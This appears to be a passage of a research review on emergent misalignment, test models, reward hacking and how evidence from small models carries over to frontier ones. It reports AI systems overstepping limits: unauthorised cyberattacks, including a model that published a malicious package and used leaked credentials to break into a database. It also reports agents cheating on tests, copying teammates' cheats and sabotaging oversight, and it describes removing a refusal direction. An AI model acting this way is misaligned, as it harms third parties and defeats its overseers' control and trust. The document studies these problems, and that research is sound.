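*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) examined 33 test models built on seven chat models with 1 billion to 32 billion parameters. Twenty had learned false facts from invented documents, six played a word-guessing game with a secret word, and one was a cat-loving model from research on subliminal learning. The other six were emergently misaligned, two of them from training on bad medical advice.

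The researchers ran each test model and its original on 10,000 pieces of text that had nothing to do with the fine-tuning. For each of the first five tokens, they calculated the average difference in internal activity,

$$\bar\delta_j = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(h_j^{\text{test}}(x_i) - h_j^{\text{original}}(x_i)\right),$$

where $h_j(x_i)$ is the activity in the middle layer at token $j$ of text $x_i$. They then translated the differences into words. At the most revealing token, between 20% and 80% of the top 20 words related to the subject of the fine-tuning. Adding the difference to a model's activity also brought that subject out in its answers. When they did this to a model trained on false facts about baking and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, it produced the heading of a cake-baking method.

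They also gave this information to GPT-5 and asked it to identify the subject of each model's training. GPT-5 identified the general subject for 91% of the models when it could try five prompts on each. Without the information, it identified 39%, even with 50 prompts. *Diff Mining* compares output probabilities and reports similar fingerprints on unrelated text, so more than one method can detect the traces.

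Minder and colleagues think narrow fine-tuning leaves a detectable trace because the model overfits. If every example has the same theme, a model can reduce its loss by representing that theme all the time. To test this, they took the part of the test model's activity that lay along the difference between the two models and replaced it with the original model's activity. The test models then predicted the fine-tuning data less well, and two of the three predicted ordinary text better. Broad chat training left little or no detectable trace. A tool that easily identifies the subject of narrow fine-tuning might therefore find nothing in a model whose fault came from varied data.

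These traces may also contribute to emergent misalignment. If training on bad medical advice shifts a model's activity on every kind of text, that shift could cause some of the harmful answers on other subjects, and mixing the same advice into varied data might do less harm. The shift is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because Li and colleagues found that harm decreases with distance from the training data, and a constant shift would not produce that pattern.

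### Models that contradict themselves

A misalignment rate of 26.8% could mean that a model always misbehaves on about a quarter of the prompts, or that it misbehaves about a quarter of the time on every prompt. Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026), in *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, looked for this second kind of inconsistency. They asked models 175 short, clear questions, 20 times each, and had Claude Opus 4.8 sort the answers to each question into positions that no one could sincerely hold together. If a fraction $p_k$ of the answers take position $k$, their measure of incoherence is

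$$H = -\sum_k p_k \log p_k,$$

and $e^H$ is the effective number of positions. An even split between two positions gives 2.

Ordinary chat models from Anthropic and OpenAI averaged about 1.06. Narrow fine-tuning of GPT-4.1 increased $H$ by 0.10 to 0.85, which multiplies the effective number of positions by 1.1 to 2.3. When asked 20 times who it was, a model trained on insecure code gave five incompatible identities. Another model, trained on harmless facts that together match Hitler's biography, was as likely to answer "Hitler" to "Who am I?" as to "Who are you?". Hitler therefore looks more like a subject the model brings up everywhere than a persona. The two least coherent models also lost 16 and 20 points on a mathematics test, so some of the incoherence may be general damage.

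*Your Model Organisms Might Be Fried*, an informal June 2026 report from the research group Arcadia Alignment, describes similar damage in test models that other teams had released. Most became less consistent in their preferences and worse at following instructions, even when their scores on a knowledge test held up. Some also leaked their training data. In one set of models, 15.2% of 18,584 answers mentioned a fictional AI system or laboratory from the training documents, often in reply to prompts unrelated to AI.

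Critics replied that some of this damage is to be expected. A model trained to answer as a poet will follow precise instructions less well, and one of the teams had deliberately trained its models without step-by-step reasoning, which probably explains why their reasoning broke down. Whether the damage matters depends on the claim being tested. An incoherent model that gives harmful advice still shows that its training can cause harmful advice, but it is a poor stand-in for a future model that consistently pursues a harmful goal.

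### One quirk, seven ways of training

*The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) tests how much the training method matters when the resulting behaviour is the same. It uses two models of about a billion parameters and three harmless quirks: repeating false facts about baking, favouring Italian dishes whenever food comes up, and mentioning submarines in any military context.

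Six of the researchers' seven methods add the quirk after normal training is over. They use example conversations, invented documents, or preference training, in which a model sees two answers to a prompt and learns to favour one, each with and without an equal amount of unrelated data. The seventh method repeats the preference-training stage of OLMo, a model whose training data is public, after altering part of the original data to fit the quirk. This is closer to how a developer might create a fault by accident. With repeat runs and other variations, the researchers made 61 test models.

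A quirk that appears more often is easier to find, however the model acquired it. The researchers therefore adjusted the training until models with the same quirk showed it about equally often, mostly to within six percentage points. They then tried to detect the quirks with four tools, including an activation oracle, which is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's internal activity.

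The tools' success still varied greatly between versions, and the ranking of the methods changed with the quirk, the tool and the base model. The most consistent pattern was that quirks from the altered OLMo stage were among the hardest to detect. Chance in training probably does not explain the variation, because reordering the baking data made little difference. However, that check used only the baking quirk, which the tools struggled to detect anyway.

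The researchers also trained 96 "student" models on the answers of models that already had a quirk. Each student had a different base model from its teacher's, to avoid subliminal learning. On average, the oracle identified the quirk 16.3% of the time in students of the trained models and 41.1% of the time in models trained directly. Szablewski and colleagues suggest that quirks are easier to identify in directly trained models partly because the style of their training data is unnatural, whereas students learn from answers in their teacher's ordinary style.

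So two models can misbehave equally often but work quite differently inside. Haseeb and Tahir's result about three attention heads may therefore not generalise, because training the same small model another way might produce the same rate of harmful answers through other heads.

### Equal faults in unequal models

In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace looked at how test models with the same fault differ in other ways. They propose checking that a test model has the intended behaviour, keeps the original model's general abilities, and produces natural-looking reasoning and internal activity.

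They applied these checks to 19 of the models from *The Model Organism Lottery*. Two of the baking models showed their quirk at the same rate, 71%, but one answered ordinary questions normally while the other repeated itself. The logit lens, a tool that translates a model's internal activity into words, worked better on models that had kept more of their general knowledge (correlation 0.76) and chat quality (0.61). Quirks tended to be harder to find in the more damaged models, whereas the traces that Minder and colleagues discovered make quirks easier to find.

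The same team retrained 80 models from another released collection, in which each model follows a hidden rule about whether to buy a car. On mathematics problems, a judge could tell the released models' reasoning from the original model's about three times in four. Preference training on the same rules made the reasoning much harder to tell apart. The logit lens's performance also tended to improve most on the models whose general abilities had recovered most.

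Finally, Wang, Bau and Wallace gave an 8-billion-parameter Llama model one of three medical biases: diagnosing rheumatoid arthritis in women, recommending aggressive treatment for young patients, or choosing low-intensity medication for Asian patients. They kept the 163 versions that had learned the bias well enough, and had another language model investigate each one. A tool similar to the logit lens showed more of the race bias in models with better medical accuracy (a correlation of 0.49), but less of the gender bias in models with better chat quality (−0.40).

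These are correlations, so something other than the damage may be helping or hindering the tools. But they make it hard to correct for an unnatural test model, because nobody can say in advance whether such a model makes a tool look better or worse than it is.

### Remedies that disagree

The most common remedy is to mix unrelated data into the fine-tuning. When Minder and colleagues added as much ordinary text as fine-tuning data, GPT-5 could no longer reliably identify the subject of the fine-tuning. The models also learned the false facts less well, especially a small Llama model. Graham and colleagues found in a small trial that mixing made models with a political slant coherent again.

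But Szablewski and colleagues, who kept the rate of the quirk constant, found no consistent effect from mixing. In eight comparisons on OLMo, mixing made the oracle much less accurate in two and much more accurate in two, and it made little difference in the other four. So part of the benefit that Minder and colleagues saw may have come from weaker learning of the false facts, although the two studies also used different models and tools.

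Wang, Bau and Wallace advise against mixing in chat data unless it is specifically needed. Mixing made their medical models' reasoning less natural in all six comparisons, partly because the models picked up the style of the added data. With one dataset, 11.1% of the reasoning came as bulleted lists, compared with 1.5% for the original model. Their models had almost no readable traces even without mixing, so it could do little to reduce them.

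They recommend preference training instead, followed by moving the weights part of the way back to the original:

$$W = (1-q)\,W_{\text{original}} + q\,W_{\text{trained}}.$$

For one model with the age bias, setting $q$ to 0.8 left the bias as frequent as before, and the bias became too rare only at 0.6 or below. As $q$ fell, medical accuracy rose from 82% to 97% of the original model's.

Gupta and colleagues' position paper argues that research on human-like faults such as deception needs stronger evidence. It separates evidence of what a model does, of the harm its behaviour causes, and of why the behaviour occurs. The bad medical adviser provides evidence of behaviour, and Haseeb and Tahir's experiments on attention heads provide some evidence of why it occurs in that one model. Nobody has shown that the model's answers would mislead real patients, which would be evidence of harm.

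They also ask researchers to test simpler explanations. For instance, some models that seemed to resist shutdown were largely responding to ambiguous instructions. In their own experiment, two deception detectors often raised false alarms over honest sarcasm and deceptive lines that a model was only reciting. For emergent misalignment, a suitable control is a model fine-tuned on equally odd but harmless data, like the one that gave misaligned answers about 5% of the time.

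One objection is that demands for better evidence delayed action on tobacco and fossil fuels long after the harm was apparent. Gupta and colleagues reply that weak evidence can justify monitoring and other precautions as long as researchers describe it as weak. This seems right, and it means that a flawed test model can be a good reason to investigate a frontier model even if it doesn't reliably predict what the investigation will find.

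### A close copy of the wrong model

A test model that passed all of these checks would show a fault at a known rate, answer ordinary questions as well as the original, and carry no readable trace of its training. Arcadia Alignment would call this realism of behaviour, because the model could pass for one that a developer might release. Training realism depends instead on whether the fault would emerge and persist in a plausible development process, which no benchmark score can establish.

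The formula for moving the weights back illustrates the problem. At $q = 0$ the model passes every check of ability and naturalness perfectly, because it *is* the original, but it has no fault. If $d$ measures the distance between two models in some respect, then

$$d(\text{test}, \text{natural}) \geq d(\text{original}, \text{natural}) - d(\text{original}, \text{test}),$$

where "natural" is a model that developed the fault in ordinary training. If that training also changed the model in many other ways, a test model that stays close to the original has to be far from the natural case.

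Making a fault harder to detect does not necessarily make it more realistic, because nobody knows how hard natural faults are to detect. Szablewski and colleagues expect faults from earlier stages of training to be harder to find, but they altered only one late stage, in very small models with harmless quirks. Their tools also generally worked best when there was a version of the model without the quirk to compare against, which the developer of a frontier model with a natural fault may not have.

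Until someone can compare test models with natural cases, the variation between training methods is useful information. The oracle's average success was 41.1% for models trained directly but only 4.8% for students of models that had acquired their quirk in the altered preference-training stage. A developer who had tested only one kind would have had no reason to expect such a different result from the other, and the result for a natural fault could differ from both.

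## Evidence from frontier models themselves

Some of the missing evidence comes from developers, who can experiment on their own frontier models and sometimes see faults in them that nobody introduced on purpose.

### Bad advice in GPT-4o

For *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, OpenAI researchers generated 6,000 questions in each of eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance. They paired the questions with correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers, fine-tuned a copy of GPT-4o on each set, and tested each copy on 44 questions that might bring out misaligned answers. Every set of wrong answers made the model broadly misaligned. For example, a copy trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank when asked for quick ways to make money. None of the sets of correct answers made the model broadly misaligned.

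Bad advice had a stronger effect than insecure code, as it does in small models, although the researchers attributed this to how they had generated the data. A version of GPT-4o without safety training was about as susceptible as the ordinary one, so the fine-tuning was not simply undoing safety training. All these results were in the same direction as those from the small models. But much stronger models have since replaced GPT-4o, and applying its results to them is again an extrapolation.

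The researchers also varied the share of bad examples in a fixed total of 6,000. Bad health advice caused mild misalignment when it made up a quarter of the examples, while insecure code did so only at three quarters. This is OpenAI's closest test of whether bad advice matters when it is a small part of the training data, though the setup still differs greatly from pretraining.

To see what had changed inside GPT-4o, the researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a model's internal activity into features, many of which people can interpret. From 2.1 million features, they picked the 1,000 that fine-tuning on wrong answers had strengthened most and added each one to the original model's activity to see whether it caused misalignment. The toxic persona feature had the strongest effect. In ordinary text, it responds mainly to quotations from morally questionable characters. Adding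 it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned copies.

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, then looked for such features in four open-weight models. Fine-tuning on bad data strengthened features related to jailbreaks, sarcasm, deception and manipulation, and strengthening a single feature could make a well-behaved model give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time. Interventions in both GPT-4o and open-weight models now support the general claim that fine-tuning on bad data amplifies personas the model learned in pretraining. The claim should stay general because different bad datasets gave GPT-4o different mixtures of misbehaviour, none of which matched the effect of any one feature. This fits Li and colleagues' evidence that fine-tuning does not switch on a single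 evil character.

### Rewarding the wrong thing

Much of a modern model's training is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behavior that earns high scores. The OpenAI researchers used reinforcement learning to train o3-mini, a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers, with a grader that rewarded wrong answers. Misalignment increased during training. A score carries much less information than a full example answer, so the researchers took this result to mean that broad misalignment is easy for a model to reach, perhaps because the model already had a representation of it from pretraining.

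However, no developer would tell a grader to reward bad advice. Reward hacking, where a model earns a high score by exploiting a flaw in the grading, is a more likely accident. When OpenAI's researchers trained a model that cheated on real coding tasks, it became more deceptive and more inclined to sabotage oversight, but it scored 0% on their main test of misalignment. Fine-tuning on text written by people caused broad misalignment only when the resulting model was slightly incoherent or the original model was already slightly misaligned. In these experiments, the broad effect got weaker as the training got more realistic. It was also easy to undo, since 35 small updates on secure code removed nearly all the misalignment that insecure code had caused. Misalignment that arose midway through a developer's real training would have to persist through all the training that followed.

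Anthropic's experiments give more cause for concern. Its 2025 paper *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* had already reported that cheating learned in training can spread to unrelated tasks. In *Training a Misaligned Reward Seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues took a checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.8 that never carried out unauthorised cyberattacks and trained it in environments that encouraged reward hacking. Anthropic later tested the resulting model in a simplified simulation of a real break-in at another company. The model carried out the attack in 38% of runs, while eight of Anthropic's production models, including the ordinary Opus 4.8, never did.

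This doesn't contradict OpenAI's 0%, because OpenAI's main test graded answers to questions and Anthropic's graded actions in a long task. A model might well pass the first and fail the second. But Qi and colleagues set out to produce a reward hacker. Their result makes it more likely that cheating in ordinary training, where flawed tasks are scattered among sound ones, has similar effects, but it doesn't show how much cheating it takes.

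Developers also use stand-ins for their newest models. Anthropic has fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 or Claude Haiku 4.5 in most of its experiments on alignment training. One obvious advantage of an older or smaller model is lower cost. Another is that Anthropic had finished pretraining both models before it published the scenarios it tested them on, so the scenarios could not have been in their pretraining data.

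### Faults nobody planted

In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its models broke into real computer systems during cybersecurity exercises built by an outside partner. The models were told to retrieve a secret from a fictional target and that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

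The worst incident involved Claude Mythos 5. The model published a malicious software package that 15 outside machines installed, then used credentials leaked by one of them to get into a security company's database. It repeatedly wrote that the internet around it was simulated. In July, Anthropic largely accepted this explanation and described the incidents then known as closer to operational failures. By September, Anthropic had concluded that the model's reasoning was biased towards conclusions that let it continue.

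The evidence for that conclusion came from experiments on the model. Fresh copies of Mythos 5, shown each piece of output from the incident on its own, judged 79% of it to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly said so about 1% of the time. Researchers also edited the record at the point where the model was about to commit to its plan, making the internet look more obviously real. The share of continuations in which the model acknowledged that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it went ahead stayed at roughly 45%. The model dropped its original route only when the record contained an explicit statement that the host was on the live internet.

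System cards, the reports that developers publish alongside new models, had described milder cases. In one business simulation, Claude Fable 5 called price fixing unethical but later reasoned its way into doing it. The configuration error can't be the whole explanation either. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the internet after the testers had deliberately given it access.

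These cases show that serious misconduct can arise without a researcher installing it, but they are less useful for forecasting. When Anthropic built a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of 150 runs, compared with 31% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. An automated tester was trying to provoke such actions, so the rates are probably too high. The newer models also did harm only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated. The test used the same models whose behavior it was meant to predict, but it replaced the real internet with a simulated one, and the models were reasoning about that difference.

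### Why the cause is so hard to find

Anthropic had Mythos 5's training data, checkpoints and reinforcement learning records, and still found no definitive root cause for the incident. Mild biased reasoning, such as deciding that the tests won't check something, appeared in 3.4% of the episodes it checked from early in training and 2.0% of those from late in training. The rate should have risen if training had been rewarding the habit, but the company is unsure how closely these mild cases relate to the incident. It suspects, but has not confirmed, that reward hacking explains much of why some models push past boundaries more than others.

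Comparing finished models doesn't get much further. Suppose somebody attributes the fall from 82% to 33% between Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1 to extra alignment training, which we can call $a$. Let $\psi_0$ be the older recipe and $\psi_1$ the newer recipe without $a$. Then

$$\mathbb{E}[y(a)\mid\psi_1]-\mathbb{E}[y(\emptyset)\mid\psi_0]=\tau(a,y;\psi_1)+\big(\mathbb{E}[y(\emptyset)\mid\psi_1]-\mathbb{E}[y(\emptyset)\mid\psi_0]\big).$$

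The left side is the observed difference, a drop of 49 points. The first term on the right is the effect of the extra training, and the second is the difference the other changes would have made without it. If those changes account for 30 points, the extra training accounts for 19, but an observer sees only the 49. Anthropic warns that changes in its training data mix make its models hard to compare.

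König and colleagues call this confounding, and their main example is release date. Newer models need much less computing power to reach a given benchmark score. Better network designs could explain that, but developers have also increasingly tuned their training data to resemble the benchmarks, and both trends correlate with release date. To treat the observed difference as a causal effect, a researcher must assume that the second term is zero, and observational data cannot test that assumption. Researchers can adjust for confounders they can measure, but developers usually don't disclose the important ones for frontier models, and there are few models to compare.

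One team tried to remove the confounder by fine-tuning all the models in its sample on material relevant to the benchmark. König and colleagues think this approach is powerful, but it measures how well a model adapts to the test rather than what pretraining did for the model.

A developer can get better evidence by training the same checkpoint in two ways, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5. On a scale from 1 to 10, where higher means more biased reasoning, the model averaged 5.2 midway through reinforcement learning. The released version scored 4.1, and a second branch trained with more alignment exercises, such as impossible tasks that reward the model for stopping, scored 2.8. Anthropic had left early versions of these exercises out of the released model's training, partly because it feared they made the model lazy, and now considers this a mistake.

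That is much stronger evidence than a comparison between generations, but the released version's rewards had also changed to discourage unnecessary questions. If the second branch lacked this change, it could account for some of the difference. The evidence also identifies a remedy rather than an origin, since a remedy can relieve a problem that its absence didn't cause.

König and colleagues describe a cheaper design that fits an experiment inside a single training run. To find out how much a model memorises, a developer can randomly choose which of a set of documents to include in training, then compare the model's loss on the included and excluded documents. This measures the effect in the full-size target model, but every document changes the same weights, so documents can affect one another's results. The design cannot test whether training on bad medical advice causes harmful answers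 about politics, because such answers are a property of the whole model and a single run leaves no untreated model to compare it with.

### Experiments that outsiders can run

Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments on released models with about 20,000 agents (sessions in which a model works through a task with tools). Most used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. The agents got programming problems in which one test expected the wrong answer, so correct code always failed it. Their instructions forbade writing code to get around the tests.

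Of the agents working alone, 7% cheated. In teams that shared a record of everyone's submissions, 94% of agents who could see that the system had accepted a teammate's cheat then cheated too, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Vaid then changed one detail at a time. Adding a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance cut copying from 96% to 68%. Among agents working alone, a single sentence explaining that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests led 30 out of 68 to cheat.

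These are causal findings about large commercial models, so they don't need a small model to support them. But the experiments varied only what the agents read. The weights never changed, so every run of a given model had the same $\psi$, in König and colleagues' notation, and the results don't show what a different $\psi$ would have done. Even the effect of what the agents had read was much weaker when only notes were passed on. On a second problem, 70% of agents who had seen an accepted cheat earlier in the conversation cheated again, compared with 32% of those who had seen an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first one's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. Vaid leaves open whether accepted cheats would have a lasting effect if they were included in training data.

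Differences between models are hard to attribute to any particular part of training. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat, it reported the faulty test instead. Anthropic's alignment training may be the reason, but Opus 5.5 differs from OpenAI's models in nearly every part of its recipe. Vaid also notes that another team had found the reverse with earlier models, when Claude Opus 4.7 copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

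To look inside a model, Vaid again used a small one, Llama-3.1-8B. He measured how strongly its internal activity resembled that of a model told it was allowed to cheat. On a scale where 1 means full permission, an accepted cheat scored 0.49 and the same cheat without a label scored 0.35, with overlapping margins of error. Acceptance may also work as permission in GPT-5.6 Luna, but the internal evidence for this comes from a model with eight billion parameters.

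### Evidence that one company holds

Only Anthropic has the intermediate checkpoint from which it trained two versions of Mythos 5, and only OpenAI could train a sparse autoencoder on part of GPT-4o's pretraining data. Other people depend on what these companies publish or show to evaluators.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is a good example of the second arrangement, although it is about the speed of AI research rather than misalignment. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, had extensive access to private data. Anthropic could redact anything not already public, and METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster.

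The redactions left METR's conclusions in place. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR estimates capabilities are advancing at about twice their earlier rate, with a range from 1.3 to 3 times. A reader who trusts METR should take this seriously. If METR were four times as likely to reach such a conclusion when it is true as when it is false, a reader who had given it a 50% chance should raise that to 80%. But the reader can't check the reasoning, and METR says that much of the redacted evidence had more than one plausible interpretation.

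Redaction can also hide how confident a company is. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of a report that Anthropic wrote in August. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below two and called a figure above two plausible. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models of that time was low, but thought Anthropic might already have crossed its own early-warning threshold.

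Anthropic has been more open about the cybersecurity incidents. It has released the Mythos 5 transcript and given METR at least eight weeks to investigate, with access to other transcripts and to staff who may share confidential information. Outsiders can check what the model did and what it wrote at the time, but they still can't retrain it with the missing alignment exercises included.

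## What evidence would link a small experiment to a frontier model

Suppose a developer wants to know whether narrow training on bad examples will make a particular frontier model broadly harmful. Experiments on small models show that this can happen. To apply those results to the frontier model, the developer also needs bridging evidence, which is evidence from outside those experiments that the small models and the frontier model are alike in the ways that matter.

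### What the claim assumes

The claim has to be precise enough that a test could show it to be false. "Bad examples" could mean 6,000 answers containing bad medical advice. "Broadly harmful" could mean that the model gives harmful answers to at least 5% of a fixed set of questions on other subjects, while a copy trained on good advice gives them to fewer than 1%. We will call this claim $M$.

The shared assumption, $X$, is that learning to give bad answers on one subject makes a language model more likely to give harmful answers on others, by a process that doesn't depend on the model's size or maker. $X$ has to be a single fact on which both models depend, just as a single toss decided the coins in both of Bartha's boxes.

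Even if $X$ is true, the frontier model might escape for reasons of its own. $M$ also requires that:

- the model learns the bad advice as a way of answering, and doesn't recognise it as bad and treat it as an exception
- its earlier training left medical advice close enough to other subjects for the change to spread
- its safety training doesn't counteract the change.

In the worked example from the black hole debate, $M$ had a probability of 0.8 if $X$ was true and 0.2 if $X$ was false. The 0.8 is not especially cautious. If the three further assumptions are independent and each is 93% likely, the chance that all of them hold is $0.93^3$, or about 0.80.

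Even the direction of such a factor's effect is easy to get wrong. Schreiber and Goldstein found that models with better alignment scores before fine-tuning on insecure code tended to see larger drops in those scores, even after allowing for model size. If that pattern holds, careful safety training could make a frontier model more vulnerable. But a model with a higher initial score also has more room to drop, and Schreiber and Goldstein acknowledge that the pattern may only show how sensitive models are to fine-tuning in general.

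### Five replications, or one

Agreement among small models is the easiest bridging evidence to collect. In the worked case, $M$ has a probability of 0.56 before any experiment. If each success is twice as likely when $X$ is true, five independent successes multiply the odds on $X$ by $2^5 = 32$ and raise the probability of $M$ to about 0.79. But if all five experiments used the same base model and dataset, a quirk of either could have produced every result. The five successes might then count as only one, which would raise the probability of $M$ to about 0.65.

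Usually nobody knows whether the experiments share such a quirk. Suppose there is a 10% chance that they do, so that all five would succeed or fail together. The probability of five successes is then

$$0.1 \times 0.8 + 0.9 \times 0.8^5 \approx 0.375$$

if $X$ is true, and

$$0.1 \times 0.4 + 0.9 \times 0.4^5 \approx 0.049$$

if it is false. The odds on $X$ go up by a factor of about 7.6 instead of 32, and $M$ reaches only 0.75, which three independent successes would also have achieved. A small suspicion is this costly because five successes out of five are just what a shared quirk would tend to produce. If the chance of a shared quirk is 50%, $M$ gets no higher than 0.68.

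Haseeb and Tahir found similar results in three fine-tuned copies of a model, but the agreement is less impressive than it looks because the copies share a base model and all the test answers came from the medical copy. They measured how much fine-tuning increased each copy's preference for a harmful answer over a harmless one, using ten fixed pairs of answers. The average increase was 0.290 for the medical copy, 0.296 for the financial one and 0.290 for the sports one.

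Experiments that are meant to support each other should differ in model family, training data and method, and preferably in how researchers grade the answers. Gupta and colleagues point out that many studies of emergent misalignment give the grading model a leading prompt, for instance one worded as a concern that an answer might be harmful. Such a prompt could make models from five different families all look misaligned.

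König and colleagues recommend pursuing several research designs in parallel where possible, because each has its own weakness. If small training runs, comparisons between released models and experiments inside a single run all supported the same conclusion, the flaw in any one design could not explain the agreement.

### Raising the ceiling

In this example, $P(M)$ cannot exceed 0.80 however many small models agree, because small models provide evidence only about $X$. To raise this limit, the developer needs evidence that the frontier model meets the further assumptions, which would increase $P(M \mid X)$. The last column below shows the effect of a check on the frontier model that raises $P(M \mid X)$ from 0.80 to 0.95.

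| Evidence from small models | $P(X)$ | $P(M)$ without the check | $P(M)$ after passing the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.65 |
| Five replications that count as one | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.76 |
| Five independent replications | 0.98 | 0.79 | 0.93 |
| No limit on number | approaches 1 | approaches 0.80 | approaches 0.95 |

The check alone supports $M$ as much as the first small experiment did, and after the check, further small experiments can provide more support.

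A check that can raise the probability must also be able to lower it. Suppose the model had an 80% chance of passing. For $P(M \mid X)$ to have been 0.80 before the check, a failure would have to lower it to 0.20. That is also the probability of $M$ if $X$ is false, so after a failure the probability of $M$ would be 0.20 whatever anyone found in small models.

### A forecast fixed in advance

A developer can test whether size matters by using small models to predict the result in a larger one, and publishing the prediction before training the larger model. Researchers have done this for loss. Marin's *delphi 3e20 6.7Bparams 7Btokens*, an open research project's description of one of its models, reports a registered forecast of the final loss of a model with 25 billion parameters. The forecast was within 0.2% of the actual loss, and the runs used to make it took 300 times less computing power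 than the large model did.

*Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024) registered predictions about test scores and checked them on models released after the paper first appeared. The predictions were reasonably accurate, and those based on a few summary measures of capability were more accurate than those based on training compute.

The Marin project's method for forecasting test scores might be adapted to forecast misalignment. Like Magnusson and colleagues, its researchers work with the probability that small models assign to correct answers. They forecast that probability for the larger model, then use results from other models to convert it into a score. A misalignment forecast could use Haseeb and Tahir's measure of preference for harmful answers in the first step.

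The conversion would be harder because the medical and financial copies had almost the same increase in preference but different rates of misaligned answers, 26.8% and 34.5%.

Nobody appears to have published a forecast like this for emergent misalignment, although related studies have used preregistration, which means committing publicly to hypotheses and methods before collecting data. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) provides a template and lists the choices that let researchers find the result they want. *Alignment Backfire* (2026) describes four studies of safety measures in groups of AI agents, three of them preregistered. In one, the researchers had to update their plan because they substituted different models. A forecast about a commercial model could easily need updating for the same reason. These studies changed only the prompts, so they did not test predictions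 about training.

For emergent misalignment, the plan would have to specify in advance the questions, the grader, the fine-tuning data and the rule for setting the learning rate. It should also say which results would count as failure, because a vague forecast is weak evidence even when it is correct. Suppose the developer predicts only that some misalignment will appear, which has a 95% chance of being right if $X$ is true and a 70% chance if it is false. If the prediction is right, $M$ rises from 0.56 to 0.60. A prediction that the rate will be between 35% and 45% might have a 60% chance of being right if $X$ is true but only a 10% chance otherwise. If that prediction is right, $M$ rises to 0.74, nearly as much as it would after three independent replications.

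Current knowledge does not support such a narrow forecast. Schreiber and Goldstein cite a study in which a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model gave misaligned answers about 42% of the time after training on medical data, compared with 0 to 9% for the 8-billion-parameter model. But Domingues and colleagues found the smaller model slightly more susceptible.

A forecast that proves correct for smaller models can also mislead about a frontier model. Success at 70 billion parameters provides little evidence about a change that happens only in much larger models, and a frontier model is unlikely to share the training recipe of the smaller models in the series.

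### The same mechanism in both models

Researchers could also look inside both models for the same cause. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) compared the internal changes in three misaligned test models and found that they pointed in nearly the same direction, with a score of 0.90, where 1 is complete agreement. Random changes of the same form scored 0.11, about eight times the level expected from pure chance, because the comparison method creates some agreement by itself. Without a baseline like this, researchers could easily mistake agreement created by the method for a modest likeness between two models.

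Directions are hard to compare across models with different layers, so a developer would have to look for directions that have the same function. Gupta and colleagues give a good precedent from research on why models refuse harmful requests. In each of several open-weight models, researchers found a direction in the internal activity that controlled refusal. Removing it stopped the model from refusing and barely changed its scores on general tests. The direction was different in each model, but the same experiment worked in all of them.

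Such an experiment is needed because finding a pattern that accompanies misbehaviour is not enough. Gupta and colleagues note that the pattern that best predicts a behaviour can differ from the one that best controls it. They also cite work in which interpretability methods produced plausible explanations of networks with random weights.

Trott also worries that because the aflatoxin research compared living rats with human cells in a dish, some of the apparent difference between the species could have come from the difference in method. The same problem could arise in comparing language model studies, since OpenAI studied GPT-4o with a sparse autoencoder, while Haseeb and Tahir replaced attention heads in Qwen. A developer who wants to compare a small model with a large one should use the same method on both.

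If the mechanism matches, the evidence supports $X$, because it suggests that the same process drives both models. It can also raise $P(M \mid X)$, because part of the process is now known to exist in the frontier model. A match can still mislead if the frontier model has a second mechanism, as the volunteers in the TGN1412 trial did.

### A theory whose conditions someone has checked

The theorem about subliminal learning is the best example of this kind of evidence, because a developer can look up whether its own models meet the condition. There is no such theorem for emergent misalignment. The nearest equivalent is the link Li and colleagues found between harm and closeness to the training data. Zhang and colleagues have also studied whether a model's internal activity before fine-tuning can predict its later scores on individual questions.

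These are observed patterns, however, and nobody has derived the conditions under which they hold. With a theory, researchers would know which quantities they must match between two models and which they can ignore.

Such a theory could be useful despite Linnemann and Wüthrich's dilemma, because a theory can be good enough to trust without already implying the answer. Engineers used Froude's rule to convert a model ship's resistance into a full-sized ship's, but they still had to tow the model to measure its resistance. A theory of fine-tuning could likewise let researchers convert a small model's misalignment rate into a large one's, even if it couldn't predict either rate on its own.

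A theory fails to link a small experiment to a frontier model when its conclusion is weaker than it sounds or when researchers check the wrong conditions. The subliminal learning theorem, for example, covers only one small step of training. μP works even where its assumptions are false, so checking those assumptions in a new model would not tell a developer whether μP will still work there.

### An effect that nobody planted

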